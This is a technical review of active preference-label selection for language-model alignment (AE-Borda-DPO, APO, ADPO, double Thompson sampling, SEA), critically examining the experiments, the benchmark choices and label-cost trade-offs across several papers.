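The Anthropic Helpful-Harmless (HH) dataset, released in 2022, contains conversations between crowdworkers and language models. The crowdworkers saw two model-written replies at a time and picked one. In the helpfulness part, they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies, and the less harmful of the two counts as preferred.

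The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains Reddit posts from 18 subject areas, each with two comments written by people. The preference labels are inferred from Reddit votes, not from annotators comparing the comments. The preferred comment is the one that scored higher despite being posted later and having less time to collect votes. The labels therefore measure popularity with Reddit readers, and a post with a comment is a dialogue only in a loose sense.

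UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts. Several language models answered each one, and GPT-4 scored the answers. The "binarized" version, which Ji and colleagues used, has about 62,000 prompts and pairs the highest-scoring answer with one of the others. The labels therefore come from a language model, although Ji and colleagues call them human preferences. In the 2024 version of their paper, they also call the dataset "Ultrachat-binarized", which confuses it with UltraChat, the set of conversations used for supervised fine-tuning.

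The mistake also affects Ji and colleagues' defense of APPO's theoretical assumption of a minimal reward gap. They point out that the smallest gap in UltraFeedback is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and they attribute this to users' inability to perceive subtle differences. Since GPT-4 gave the scores, the gap more likely reflects how finely GPT-4 grades, and it is not evidence of a minimal gap in people's preferences.

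Mehta and colleagues added two datasets of their own. One has 217,000 *Jeopardy!* clues, each with the correct answer and a plausible wrong answer from GPT-3.5. Preferences follow a fixed rule that ranks a correct answer above an empty one and an empty one above a wrong one. The other dataset, Haikus, has 28,000 instructions to write a haiku with specific details, each paired with a satisfactory example.

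### AE-Borda-DPO with a simulated labeller

Mehta and colleagues tested AE-Borda-DPO on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B (an open research model) and Meta's Llama-3-8B. They trained GPT-2 on all four datasets, Pythia on HH and *Jeopardy!*, and Llama-3 on SHP and Haikus. The baseline, Uniform-DPO, chose both prompts and responses at random, and the rest of the training was largely the same.

The models generated new pairs of responses during training, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them, so the crowdworkers' choices in HH and the votes in SHP were not used as labels for these pairs. To measure progress, GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model, which had received only supervised fine-tuning. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, because language models can favor a response for its position.

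Mehta and colleagues report that AE-Borda-DPO had a higher win rate against the starting model than Uniform-DPO in the six combinations without *Jeopardy!*, especially later in training. They warn that the results are "somewhat noisy with high standard error". They couldn't afford to repeat the runs and the GPT-4o-mini labeling with many random seeds, and they don't say how many they used.

In their list of contributions, they claim a gain of over 13% relative to baseline methods when labels are limited. They don't say which dataset, model or baseline this refers to, so the figure isn't a usable estimate of the benefit. It also doesn't appear again in their results, which are curves without a table of win rates. It is unclear whether the gain is in percentage points. If the baseline win rate were 50%, a gain of 13 points would raise it to 63%, but a relative gain of 13% would raise it only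 to 56.5%.

The experiment also can't show which part of AE-Borda-DPO helps. The algorithm chooses a response as well as the prompt, and the response with the highest upper bound will often be better than a random one, which gives DPO better examples to learn from. An algorithm that chose responses the same way but picked prompts at random might have done just as well. Mehta and colleagues used such an algorithm, UCB-Borda, to separate the two effects in their test on random functions, but they ran no equivalent here.

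Because the labeller, GPT-4o-mini, and the judge, GPT-4o, are closely related, a policy that learns to match the labeller's preferences will probably also score well with the judge. The win rate is therefore a reasonable measure of learning from the labels, but weaker evidence of what people would prefer. The simulated labels may also be more consistent than labels from crowd workers.

### AE-DPO on existing labels

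An earlier set of experiments used the datasets' own labels, so the crowdworkers' choices and Reddit votes did count. Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B, Meta's original model from 2023, on 40% of the data and then continued training in one of four ways:

- AE-DPO chose the prompts on which the value of the best response was most uncertain.
- US-DPO chose the prompts whose responses had the greatest variance in log-probability.
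- DPO chose prompts at random.
- SFT continued supervised fine-tuning on random examples instead of learning from comparisons.

AE-DPO and US-DPO both use uncertainty to select data, but AE-DPO, like AE-Borda, ignores uncertainty about responses that are clearly not the best. If AE-DPO outperformed US-DPO, that would support measuring uncertainty about the decision rather than about the responses in general.

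Each run used 100,000 samples. A language model judged how often the policy's response beat the response people had preferred in the dataset. Mehta and colleagues name GPT-3.5 as this judge in one place and GPT-4 in another. On both HH and SHP, AE-DPO did best late in training, ahead of US-DPO and the two methods that sampled at random. The team again calls the results noisy and says it lacked the resources to run many seeds.

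The final win rates are averaged over the last four evaluations of each run and over all seeds. Averaging over evaluations smooths the results but does little to rule out a lucky run, because four checkpoints from one run are much more alike than four separate runs. The budget of 100,000 samples is also large, given that HH has only about 160,000 training pairs. An advantage near the end of that budget is weak evidence about what active selection can do with a few thousand samples.

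Even so, this is the only experiment in the three papers whose preference labels clearly came from people. It used existing labels, so no labeller had to judge the pairs with the highest estimated uncertainty.

### Learning when not to answer

On *Jeopardy!*, Mehta and colleagues tested whether a model learned to leave the answer empty when it would have been wrong. They did not expect preference training to teach the models new facts, since learning who the first two US presidents were doesn't help a model name the third. They also made each model produce a non-empty answer, used GPT-3.5 to check it, and compared how often the model abstained on clues it would have got right and on clues it would have got wrong.

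In the offline runs, AE-DPO was the only method that learned to abstain more often when its answer would have been wrong, and the increase was modest. Ordinary DPO quickly learned not to abstain. No method abstained more than a couple of percent of the time on clues it would have answered correctly. This is the desired behavior, but a model that rarely abstains can easily achieve it.

AE-Borda-DPO abstained more often than Uniform-DPO on clues it would have got wrong, but both did so rarely. Mehta and colleagues explain that they can't control which comparisons include an empty answer when the model writes its own responses. If the model never leaves an answer empty, the labeller can't prefer an empty answer to a wrong one. Overall win rates on *Jeopardy!* did not improve significantly for any method. These results give some support to the claim that active selection reduces false answers,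 but the effect is small and depends on which responses the comparisons contain.

### APO on a harder mix of HH pairs

Das and colleagues tested APO on the single-turn conversations in HH with gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. They scored every response with a reward model based on Mistral-7B, which they treated as the true reward. They then sorted the pairs by how far the preferred response was ahead and built a training pool of 8,000 pairs, with more close calls than in the original data:

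| Lead of the preferred response | Available pairs | Share | Pairs in the training pool | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | about 7,500 | 43% | 4,500 | 56% |
| 1 to 3 | about 6,500 | 38% | 2,500 | 31% |
| More than 3 | about 3,300 | 19% | 1,000 | 13% |

They say they chose this mix to highlight the importance of selecting prompts carefully, and that random sampling is more likely to hurt performance in such a setting. A random sample of 2,000 pairs from the training pool would contain about 1,125 close calls and 250 pairs with a clear winner, compared with about 870 and 380 from the original mix.

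APO can avoid some pairs of nearly equally good responses without knowing the labels, because it favors pairs whose responses have very different features. Responses with similar rewards often have similar features, but two equally good answers can also be completely different. If pairs of nearly equally good responses improve the reward model less, APO benefits from skipping them, and it benefits more when the pool contains more of them.

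The test set adds to this possible advantage. Das and colleagues drew its 2,000 pairs from a separate part of HH and don't mention weighting them. If the test set is unweighted, random selection trains on a harder mix than the one used to test it, while APO may partly restore the original balance. Running both methods on an unweighted pool would have shown how much of APO's advantage depends on the mix. The shift from 43% to 56% close calls is moderate, so some of the advantage might well remain.

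The selection also excludes pairs in which the Mistral reward model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one by more than 1. The model's scores most clearly contradict the original labels in these pairs, so excluding them makes the training data more consistent than HH.

Das and colleagues don't make clear whether the training labels were the crowdworkers' original choices or came from the Mistral model. This matters most for pairs of similar quality, which people might not label consistently but a reward model would, like the classifier in the film-review task.

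The experiments compared the accuracy of the reward models for budgets of up to 4,000 labels, half the pool. APO was more accurate than random selection whether it collected the labels in 5 batches or in 20. Both methods did better with 20 batches, but this may be due to extra training rather than more adaptive choice of pairs. Each batch was followed by ten more passes of training, so using 20 batches meant four times as many rounds of training for the same number of labels.

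For the final test, each method trained a reward model on 2,000 labels in 20 batches, and PPO then trained a policy on about 500 prompts. The Mistral reward model scored the APO policy's response higher on 60% of the 2,000 test prompts. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so chance variation between prompts can't explain the result. But Das and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and PPO can produce noticeably different policies from one run to the next.

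APO's policy needed fewer labels on the film-review task. On HH, both methods used the same number of labels, so the result is a gain in quality. Das and colleagues don't say how many more labels random sampling would have needed to match the APO policy.

### ADPO with half the labels

Ji and colleagues began with Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral-7B, with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Ordinary DPO trained on all 62,000 UltraFeedback labels. ADPO used the same pairs with a threshold of 1.5, requesting about 32,000 labels and using pseudo-labels for the rest. Both methods trained only adapter weights.

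They evaluated the models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face. ARC contains school science questions, HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense, and MMLU covers academic subjects. GSM8K has mathematical word problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The table also includes a checkpoint of the ordinary DPO run, saved after about 35,700 labels:

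| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO, 35,700 labels | DPO, 62,000 labels | ADPO, 32,000 labels | ADPO minus full DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 58.28 | 60.24 | 60.58 | 61.26 | +0.68 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.36 | 41.41 | 41.88 | 45.52 | +3.64 |
| Winogrande | 76.40 | 77.27 | 77.19 | 76.64 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K | 27.90 | 30.17 | 29.72 | 28.51 | −1.21 |
| HellaSwag | 80.72 | 82.28 | 82.34 | 83.21 | +0.87 |
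| MMLU | 60.10 | 60.23 | 60.22 | 58.89 | −1.33 |
| Mean of all six | 57.29 | 58.60 | 58.66 | 59.01 | +0.35 |
| Mean without TruthfulQA | 60.68 | 62.04 | 62.01 | 61.70 | −0.31 |

ADPO has a higher average than DPO only because of TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks together, it is about 0.3 points worse than DPO, and on MMLU it falls below the starting model. Ji and colleagues suggest that overfitting or unstable training may explain the weaker results. But if instability can lower a benchmark score by a point, it could also produce ADPO's 0.35-point lead in the average, and they report no repeated runs that would help check this.

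At the 35,700-label checkpoint, DPO had made 1.31 of the 1.37 points it would gain in total on these tests. Stopping there would have saved 42% of the labels and lost only 0.06 points, though a run planned for that number of labels might have scored slightly differently, because the learning rate was still falling at the checkpoint. Matching full DPO with half the labels is therefore an easy target here, even for a method with no selection rule.

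### The contribution of pseudo-labels

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of the pseudo-labels by testing a version of ADPO that left out the unlabelled pairs. With three thresholds, this version requested between 38,000 and 43,000 labels and scored between 58.44 and 58.50.

The DPO checkpoint scored 58.60 with fewer labels and no selection. This is the paper's closest test of changing only the choice of comparisons while keeping the training method fixed, and it shows no benefit from ADPO's rule. The differences are too small to conclude that the rule is harmful. But the full version of ADPO scored 59.01 with fewer labels than any of these, so its advantage must come from the pseudo-labels, possibly in combination with the selection.

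Results for other thresholds also suggest that pseudo-labels account for the improvement on TruthfulQA. Lowering the threshold from 1.8 to 1.0 cut the number of labels from 43,000 to 16,000 but raised the TruthfulQA score from 43.2 to 48.4. The score would be unlikely to rise with fewer labels if the improvement came from choosing them well. Over the same range, the GSM8K score fell from 29.3 to 20.4, 7.5 points below the model's score before preference training.

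One possible explanation is the way TruthfulQA is scored. The version used here measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers in a fixed list, not whether the answers it writes are true. Pseudo-labels push apart the probabilities of responses the model already ranks differently, so they could change this score without making the model's own answers more truthful. Ji and colleagues did not test this explanation.

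Of the four thresholds tested, 1.5 gave the best average. At 1.0 and 1.3, ADPO scored 58.12 and 58.59, slightly below full DPO. As with APPO, searching for the right threshold would use up labels.

### ADPO on dialogue benchmarks

None of the six benchmarks measures how well a model holds a conversation, which is the main thing preference training is meant to improve. Ji and colleagues addressed this in a February 2025 revision. They trained all of the models' weights and added a second starting model, Zephyr-Gemma, based on Google's Gemma-7B. They used dpo-mix-7k for its preference data, a small mixture of datasets labeled mainly by language models.

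The experiments also used two benchmarks of open-ended answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers with those GPT-4-Turbo gave earlier to the same prompts. Because judges tend to prefer longer answers, AlpacaEval also reports a win rate statistically corrected for length.

| Model | Method | Labels | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, uncorrected |
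|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta | Starting model | 0 | 6.39 | 4.59% | 4.69% |
| Zephyr-Beta | DPO | 62,000 | 7.41 | 13.57% | 12.67% |
| Zephyr-Beta | ADPO | 16,000 | 7.20 | 12.67% | 12.02% |
| Zephyr-Gemma | Starting model | 0 | 5.59 | 0.13% | 0.62% |
| Zephyr-Gemma | DPO | 6,751 | 5.72 | 10.70% | 3.68% |
| Zephyr-Gemma | ADPO | 3,652 | 6.51 | 15.85% | 3.81% |

On Zephyr-Beta, the model from the earlier experiments, ADPO did slightly worse than DPO on both benchmarks. With about a quarter of the labels, it achieved 79% of DPO's improvement on MT-Bench and 90% of DPO's improvement in length-corrected win rate. This could be worthwhile for a developer who pays for each label.

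It is hard to know how much of this saving comes from ADPO, because the revision gives no dialogue scores for DPO with 16,000 labels. On the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, DPO's scores had almost stopped improving after about 30,000 labels on ARC, 20,000 on TruthfulQA and 15,000 on HellaSwag. If its dialogue scores leveled off just as early, DPO with 16,000 randomly chosen labels would also have come close to the full run.

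ADPO did better than DPO on Zephyr-Gemma. Its lead on AlpacaEval was 5.15 points with the correction for length but 0.13 points without it, which is equivalent to about one of the benchmark's 805 prompts. Both trained models' answers average about 9,000 characters, five times as long as Zephyr-Beta's, and the correction is less reliable for such unusually long answers. The gain on MT-Bench, from 5.72 to 6.51, is better evidence, although it comes from a single reported result on 80 questions.

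The revision also keeps only three of the six original benchmarks: ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. ADPO had beaten DPO on these three in 2024 and lost on the other three. An appendix repeats the old results but averages them over only the three remaining benchmarks, which raises ADPO's lead from 0.35 points to 1.73 with no change in the models. In the new runs, ADPO leads by 3.08 points on Zephyr-Beta and 2.57 on Zephyr-Gemma, and TruthfulQA contributes more than 70% of each lead.

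The TruthfulQA score is also sensitive to how the model is trained. DPO's score on Zephyr-Beta rose from 41.88 in 2024 to 45.15 in the revision, which used the same preference data but trained all the weights and used a different learning rate. That 3.27-point increase is nearly as large as the one that gave ADPO its lead in the original experiment.

In the abstract of the September 2025 journal version, Ji and colleagues write that ADPO matches DPO with about half the queries. This is fair for the Zephyr-Beta results if a small loss on the dialogue benchmarks counts as a match. They also describe the queries as requests for human preferences, which is inaccurate because a language model had already supplied the labels.

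### Fewer labels or a better model

Converting a gain in quality into a number of labels saved requires knowing the baseline's learning curve. The conversion can be misleading when the curve is nearly flat. In the DPO run on UltraFeedback, going from 35,700 labels to 62,000 raised the average by 0.06 points. A method 0.06 points ahead at 35,700 labels could therefore appear to save 26,300 labels, even though a difference that small could easily be noise. On a steep part of the curve, a much larger gain in quality might correspond to a saving of only a few hundred labels.

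The table below reports each result as the researchers measured it. All the trained models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the newest, Llama-3-8B, was released in April 2024.

| Method and dataset | Model | Labeller | Baseline | Result | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Borda-DPO on HH, SHP and Haikus | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | DPO with random queries | Better quality at equal labels, mainly late in training | Few, number not given |
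| AE-DPO on HH and SHP | Llama-7B | Crowdworkers (HH), Reddit votes (SHP) | Random DPO, US-DPO, further fine-tuning | Better quality at equal labels, late in a run of 100,000 samples | Few, number not given |
| AE-DPO on *Jeopardy!* | Llama-7B | Fixed rule | Same three methods | Modestly more abstention on clues it would have got wrong | Few, number not given |
| APO on reweighted HH | gemma-2b | Mistral-7B reward model or crowdworkers | Random pairs | Better quality at equal labels: 60% win rate with 2,000 each | Not given |
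| ADPO on UltraFeedback, 2024 | Zephyr-7B, adapter weights only | GPT-4 | DPO on all pairs | 48% fewer labels, average 0.35 points higher | Not given |
| ADPO on UltraFeedback, 2025 | Zephyr-7B, all weights | GPT-4 | DPO on all pairs | 74% fewer labels, slightly worse on dialogue benchmarks | Not given |
| ADPO on dpo-mix-7k, 2025 | Zephyr-Gemma | Mainly language models | DPO on all pairs | 46% fewer labels, better on dialogue benchmarks | Not given |

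## How active collection compares with standard reward-model RLHF

Mehta and colleagues and Ji and colleagues tested active selection inside DPO. Das and colleagues trained a reward model but chose among existing pairs. None of these experiments shows what a developer would gain by replacing the standard RLHF pipeline. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing RLHF implementations as offline, meaning developers collect the preference data once, from fixed models.

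An active method can depart from the ordinary pipeline in four ways:

- The learner chooses the queries instead of drawing them at random.
- The responses come from the latest version of the model instead of the starting one.
- The reward model keeps learning from new labels while the policy trains.
- The policy learns directly from the labels, with no reward model.

Only the first is active selection. If a method makes several of these changes and needs fewer labels, any of them could be responsible.

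### Choosing among one model's responses

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, changed only the choice of query. Their language model, Google's Gemini Nano, stayed the same throughout. It wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and one of four rules picked two of them for comparison:

| Rule | Which two responses it picks |
|---|---|
| Passive | Two at random |
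| Boltzmann | Two at random, favoring high estimated rewards |
| Infomax | The pair whose outcome an ensemble of reward models disagrees about most |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that could each be the best |

After every 32 labels, the learner updated its reward model, a small network on top of Gemini Nano's last layer. There was no PPO step. For each test prompt, Gemini Nano generated another 100 responses, and the one with the highest reward-model score became the answer.

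The prompts came from the helpfulness part of HH, and the labeller was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. It sampled its choices with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so two labels for the same query agreed only about 62% of the time. Agreement would be at that level if the better response won about three in four duels.

Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five runs. It needed about a tenth of the labels to match the win rate that passive collection reached with 30,000. Boltzmann sampling was the best rule that used no uncertainty estimates, but it was well behind double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind.

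The Boltzmann result helps to explain the tenfold saving. At the low temperatures that worked best, the Boltzmann rule mostly compares responses with high estimated rewards, similar to those an improved language model would produce. It therefore outperforms passive collection because it compares better responses. Double Thompson sampling improves on it further by using uncertainty.

The experiment also suited active selection. The reward model was used to pick the best of 100 responses, but only about one random pair in 110 compares two of the top ten. Each update also used only the latest 3,200 labels, whereas ordinary RLHF trains on all of them. Passive collection with 30,000 labels was therefore probably a weaker baseline here than it would be in practice.

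### Double Thompson sampling with three responses

Huasen Wu and Xin Liu introduced double Thompson sampling in 2016 for dueling bandits without contexts. Dwaracherla and colleagues represent uncertainty with ten small reward networks that start from different random weights. Suppose that there are only four networks and that they score three responses as follows:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
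|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Network 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| Network 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Network 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Draw a network at random and take its favorite response. This is A with probability 75% and B with probability 25%.
2. Draw again and take that network's favorite as the opponent. If it is the same response, keep drawing. With A in first place, the draws continue until network 4 comes up and picks B.
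3. If 30 draws all fail to produce a different response, pick the opponent at random.
4. Request a label and train all the networks on it.

The duel is almost certain to be between A and B. No network ranks C first, so C can enter only through step 3.

Infomax would compare B with C, because the networks' predictions of B's chance of beating C range from 60% to 99%, while their predictions of A's chance of beating B range only from 40% to 60%. The label would mostly show how bad C is, which doesn't affect the final choice between A and B. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this weakness explains infomax's later results.

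If A keeps winning, network 4 will eventually rank it first too. Every draw then returns A, and step 3 pairs it with a random opponent. The algorithm has no rule for skipping a label, so it can keep requesting comparisons on a prompt after the best response is clear.

### Gains in reward-model accuracy

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) adds a similar rule to an otherwise ordinary RLHF loop. The rule chooses the first response by Thompson sampling, then scores each possible opponent on a weighted mix of the opponent's estimated quality and the uncertainty about the duel's outcome. The uncertainty estimates come from a last-layer Bayesian method applied to roughly 512 weights.

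The experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with prompts from HH and labels from PairRM, an existing reward model. A reward model trained on 1,400 labels predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly with the best weighting, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but these came from a single run.

The larger gap may not be better evidence, because random selection scored lower with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs or test sets. Still, all five weightings beat random selection at both budgets. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested the reward model's accuracy, rather than using human raters to test a policy trained on it.

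Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, ran a similar test on a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 6,400 labels from UltraFeedback. They combined random and active selection with two ways of fitting the reward model. One was ordinary maximum likelihood, and the other was a faster update that processes each label once. The results are averages over five runs:

| Fitting method | Random selection | Active selection | Gain |
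|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 69.51% | 69.82% | 0.31 points |
| One-pass update | 68.97% | 70.43% | 1.46 points |

The active rule with maximum likelihood is essentially APO, and its gain is smaller than the reported variation of about half a point between runs. The gain with the one-pass update is clearer. Most of the apparent reduction in labels does not require active selection. Li and colleagues claim that their method matches passive learning with 21% of the labels, but random selection with the same 6,400 labels was at most 1.5 points behind.

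The gains may be modest partly because UltraFeedback supplies only one pair of responses per prompt, so the learner could choose only the prompt. Dwaracherla and colleagues had 100 responses per prompt, which gave 4,950 possible pairs. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because one measures accuracy on fixed pairs and the other measures the quality of the chosen responses.

### Fresh responses and active choice at scale

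Once a developer starts training the language model, its newer responses may be more useful to compare than its old ones, even if the pairs are random. The Google DeepMind group behind the 2024 experiment tested this in a follow-up. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four pipelines on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters:

| Pipeline | Source of responses | Reward model | Pair to label |
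|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Fitted before policy training | Random |
| Periodic | New model after every 25,600 labels | Refitted each time | Random |
| Online | Current model | Updated after every 64 labels | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current model | Updated after every 64 labels | Most uncertain two of 16 |

The last pipeline uses the infomax rule and measures uncertainty by the disagreement among 100 small networks that share the reward model's main body. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback provided the labels and judged the final policies.

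The information-directed pipeline matched the offline pipeline's win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels, compared with 200,000. This is the most direct evidence that an active method can beat standard reward-model RLHF by a wide margin, at least with simulated labels. But the tenfold saving reflects the whole pipeline, not active choice alone. The online and information-directed pipelines differ almost only in how they choose pairs, so the gap between them isolates the effect of active choice. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves and conclude that active choice adds a large gain, but they give no label count for the online pipeline that would show how much of the tenfold saving comes from active choice.

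Fresh responses are also not the only source of the difference between the offline and online pipelines. The offline policy trains on random pairs scored by the reward model, while the online policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses. The online update also includes an "affirmative nudge". Normally, the update raises or lowers a response's probability in proportion to its predicted chance of winning minus one half. The nudge adds a small constant, so winners gain a little more and losers lose a little less. Without it, online training improved for a while and then collapsed.

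The paper's examples suggest that one benefit of active choice is avoiding near-duplicate responses, on which random selection can waste labels. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A rule that only avoided near-duplicates might achieve part of the gain, but the experiment didn't test one.

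Asghari and colleagues also project that a million active labels would match a billion offline ones. They extrapolate each win-rate curve with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where *n* is the number of labels, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the results. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, *b* has to be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. A billion labels is also 5,000 times the largest number they tested, so the projection is far weaker evidence than the measured result.

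### What the ablations separate

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed breakdown. Its experiments used an algorithm called SEA to train Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with a budget of 50,000 labels. A separate reward model supplied the labels, and each experiment was run three times. SEA uses an ensemble to choose queries but trains the policy with DPO or a similar method, so the experiments don't test the standard PPO pipeline.

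Even without active selection, training on fresh responses beat offline training at every model size and with all three training methods. SEA matched the win rates of the passive online version using between a fifth and half as many labels. This reduction is in addition to the benefit of fresh responses, but it is only partly due to active selection, because after an initial period the ensemble labels about 30% of SEA's training data, and those labels are left out of the label count.

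To separate the components, Liu and colleagues trained several variants at the smallest size:

| Variant | Source of responses | Choice of pair | Ensemble labels for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Current model | Random | No |
| SEA without ensemble labels | Current model | Active | No |
| Full SEA | Current model | Active | Yes |
| Fixed policy | Starting model | Active | No policy training |

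Full SEA did best, followed by SEA without ensemble labels and then online DPO. The order was the same when the ensemble picked the best of several responses at test time. The gap between SEA without ensemble labels and online DPO measures the benefit of active choice with fresh responses. The fixed-policy variant, which follows the design of Dwaracherla and colleagues, stopped improving once its reward model had converged, because it could only choose among the starting model's responses.

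Completely separating the effect of fresh responses from that of active choice would require four versions of the same pipeline, pairing old or fresh responses with random or active choice. None of the three studies has all four. Dwaracherla and colleagues never update the language model. Asghari and colleagues have no version that combines active choice with old responses. Liu and colleagues tested one, but it doesn't train a policy. So it is unclear whether fresh responses make active choice more valuable or provide some of the same benefit.

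These three studies draw prompts at random and select only the responses, whereas AE-Borda and APO select both, so the studies don't test prompt selection. Asghari and colleagues list it as future work.

The advantage of active collection can also depend on model size. APL, an earlier active method based on DPO, clearly beat random selection with the one-billion-parameter model but did only about as well as random selection with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. SEA kept its lead at the larger size, but the APL result is a reason for caution about tests on very small models such as Pythia-70M.

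### The best rule depends on what is learning

Liu and colleagues also compared three ways to pick a pair, and their ranking contradicts DeepMind's 2024 result. Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during data collection, which would suit a service with live users, but it produced the worst final policy. Picking by uncertainty alone came second. The best final policy came from picking the first response by Thompson sampling and its opponent by uncertainty about the duel. In the three-response example, this rule would usually compare A with C rather than with B.

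Their explanation is that two similarly good responses give the policy little to learn from, because DPO makes smaller updates on such pairs. The 2024 experiment didn't have this problem because it trained only the reward model.

The DeepMind group switched from double Thompson sampling to infomax in 2026. This may be because a model in training already produces mostly good responses, so infomax uses fewer labels on poor ones. Asghari and colleagues don't report a comparison between the two rules, so this is a guess.

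They report that none of their attempts to update the policy without a reward model could compete with their online RLHF, although the best attempt improved on offline RLHF. This weakens the case for active methods that rely on DPO alone, but the group had tuned its own algorithm extensively and gives few details of the alternatives. One advantage of a reward model is that it can score responses nobody has labelled. After each batch of labels, the group's policy also trains on 64 new prompts using only the reward model's scores. SEA's ensemble labels have much the same purpose.

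### What active collection costs

Active methods sample more responses per label, but they do not necessarily generate more in total, because they can need fewer labels. The information-directed pipeline generates 32 responses per label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for an unlabelled prompt. The offline pipeline generates about four, two for the label and two for policy training. At the label budgets where the two perform equally well, the active pipeline generates 640,000 responses and the offline pipeline generates 800,000.

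Scoring adds little computation when the ensemble's networks share one language model. Asghari and colleagues use 100 networks, which increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. When Li and colleagues actively selected from existing pairs, training took only about 2% longer.

Waiting for labels could reduce the savings from active collection. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and the model can't choose the next batch until the last label arrives. Suppose 64 people each label one pair per round, and a typical comparison takes one minute but the slowest in each round takes five. The rounds would take 26 hours, or about 1,670 hours of paid time if the labellers are paid while they wait. Offline collection of 200,000 labels needs no waiting and would take about 3,330 paid hours, so active collection would use a tenth of the labels but about half the paid time.

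A smaller team labelling several pairs per round would wait less. Another option, which Liu and colleagues suggest but leave for future work, is to generate the next batch with a slightly outdated model while the current one trains. This would keep both the hardware and the labellers busy.

Another possible drawback is that labels chosen for one model may be less useful for the next. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that such labels can be reused. They collected responses from 30 language models and used an ensemble to choose pairs. They then used the resulting data to train a separate reward model, and to train separate policies with DPO and two other methods. The datasets from their best selection rules worked well for all of these, though double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection for the reward model and DPO. They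 say that they saved mainly on annotation, since generating all the responses in advance took a lot of computation.

The data in that experiment came from many models. SEA and the DeepMind pipelines compare responses from the model in training, and neither study tests whether a different model could learn equally well from the same labels. Reusing labels matters to a developer who trains new models regularly, because a random dataset of 200,000 labels used for ten models costs as much per model as collecting 20,000 new labels for each.

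### A budget example

Suppose a developer already trains online and needs 50,000 labels with random pairs to reach a target quality. Each response costs half a cent. Random collection generates two responses per label, for one cent. Active collection generates 20 and spends another cent on scoring them, for 11 cents. Setting up the active system costs an extra $5,000, and all other costs are the same. With SEA's range of savings, the developer would need between 10,000 and 25,000 active labels:

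| Price of a label | Random, 50,000 labels | Active, 25,000 labels | Active, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $5,500 | $10,250 | $7,100 |
| $0.50 | $25,500 | $20,250 | $11,100 |
| $5.00 | $250,500 | $132,750 | $56,100 |

Active collection breaks even at a label price of about 29 cents if it halves the number of labels needed, and at about 14 cents if it cuts the number to a fifth. If it saves only 9% of the labels, each label has to cost more than $2 for it to break even.

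These figures assume that labellers are paid only for the comparisons they make. If paying them to wait doubles the price of an active label from 50 cents to a dollar, the 25,000 active labels cost $32,750 in total, $7,250 more than random collection. At $5 a label, the same doubling raises the active total to $257,750, slightly more than random collection. A method that halves the number of labels therefore saves money only if its labellers spend little paid time waiting.

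## Trials in which dueling-bandit rules did worse than random selection

Double Thompson sampling and infomax each beat random selection in one of the DeepMind experiments. When Melikidze and colleagues used the same two rules to build datasets for DPO, the resulting policies were worse than policies trained on random pairs. Two new rules, which pair a good response with a bad one, did much better than random selection.

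### Thirty models and one label per prompt

The ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline takes about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and has 30 open models answer each one. The models have between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, so the responses vary widely in quality. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts each response's reward, with upper and lower bounds based on how much the networks disagree. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses, and a language model, Qwen3-235B, labels the pair. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble trains on the labels collected so far. Every prompt gets one pair, so the rules don't choose which prompts to label.

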